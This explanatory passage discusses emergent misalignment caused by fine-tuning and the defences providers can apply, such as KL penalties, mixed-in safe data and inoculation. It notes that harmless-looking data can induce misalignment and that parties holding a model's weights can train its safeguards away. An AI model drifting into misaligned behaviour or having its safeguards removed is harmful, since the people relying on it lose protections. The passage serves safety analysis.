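When a company fine-tunes a model through an online service, the customer supplies the data and the provider runs the training. The provider can therefore add a KL penalty, mix in safe data or limit the learning rate, whether or not the customer asks. Of the defences that Kaczér and colleagues tested, the KL penalty and inoculation add negligible computation, and the safe data lengthen training by about 5%. The greater drawback is that the model may not learn some customers' unusual but legitimate tasks.

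Screening the data instead isn't enough, because harmless-looking data can have the same effect. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

Someone who has a model's weights and wants to remove its safeguards can train it with any objective, so gentler objectives protect against accidents but not against determined misuse. Even a careful developer could undo a defence by accident. The narrow solution that Soligo, Turner and colleagues obtained lasted only while the penalty was applied, so another customer's ordinary fine-tuning on similar data could be enough to make the harmful behaviour spread.
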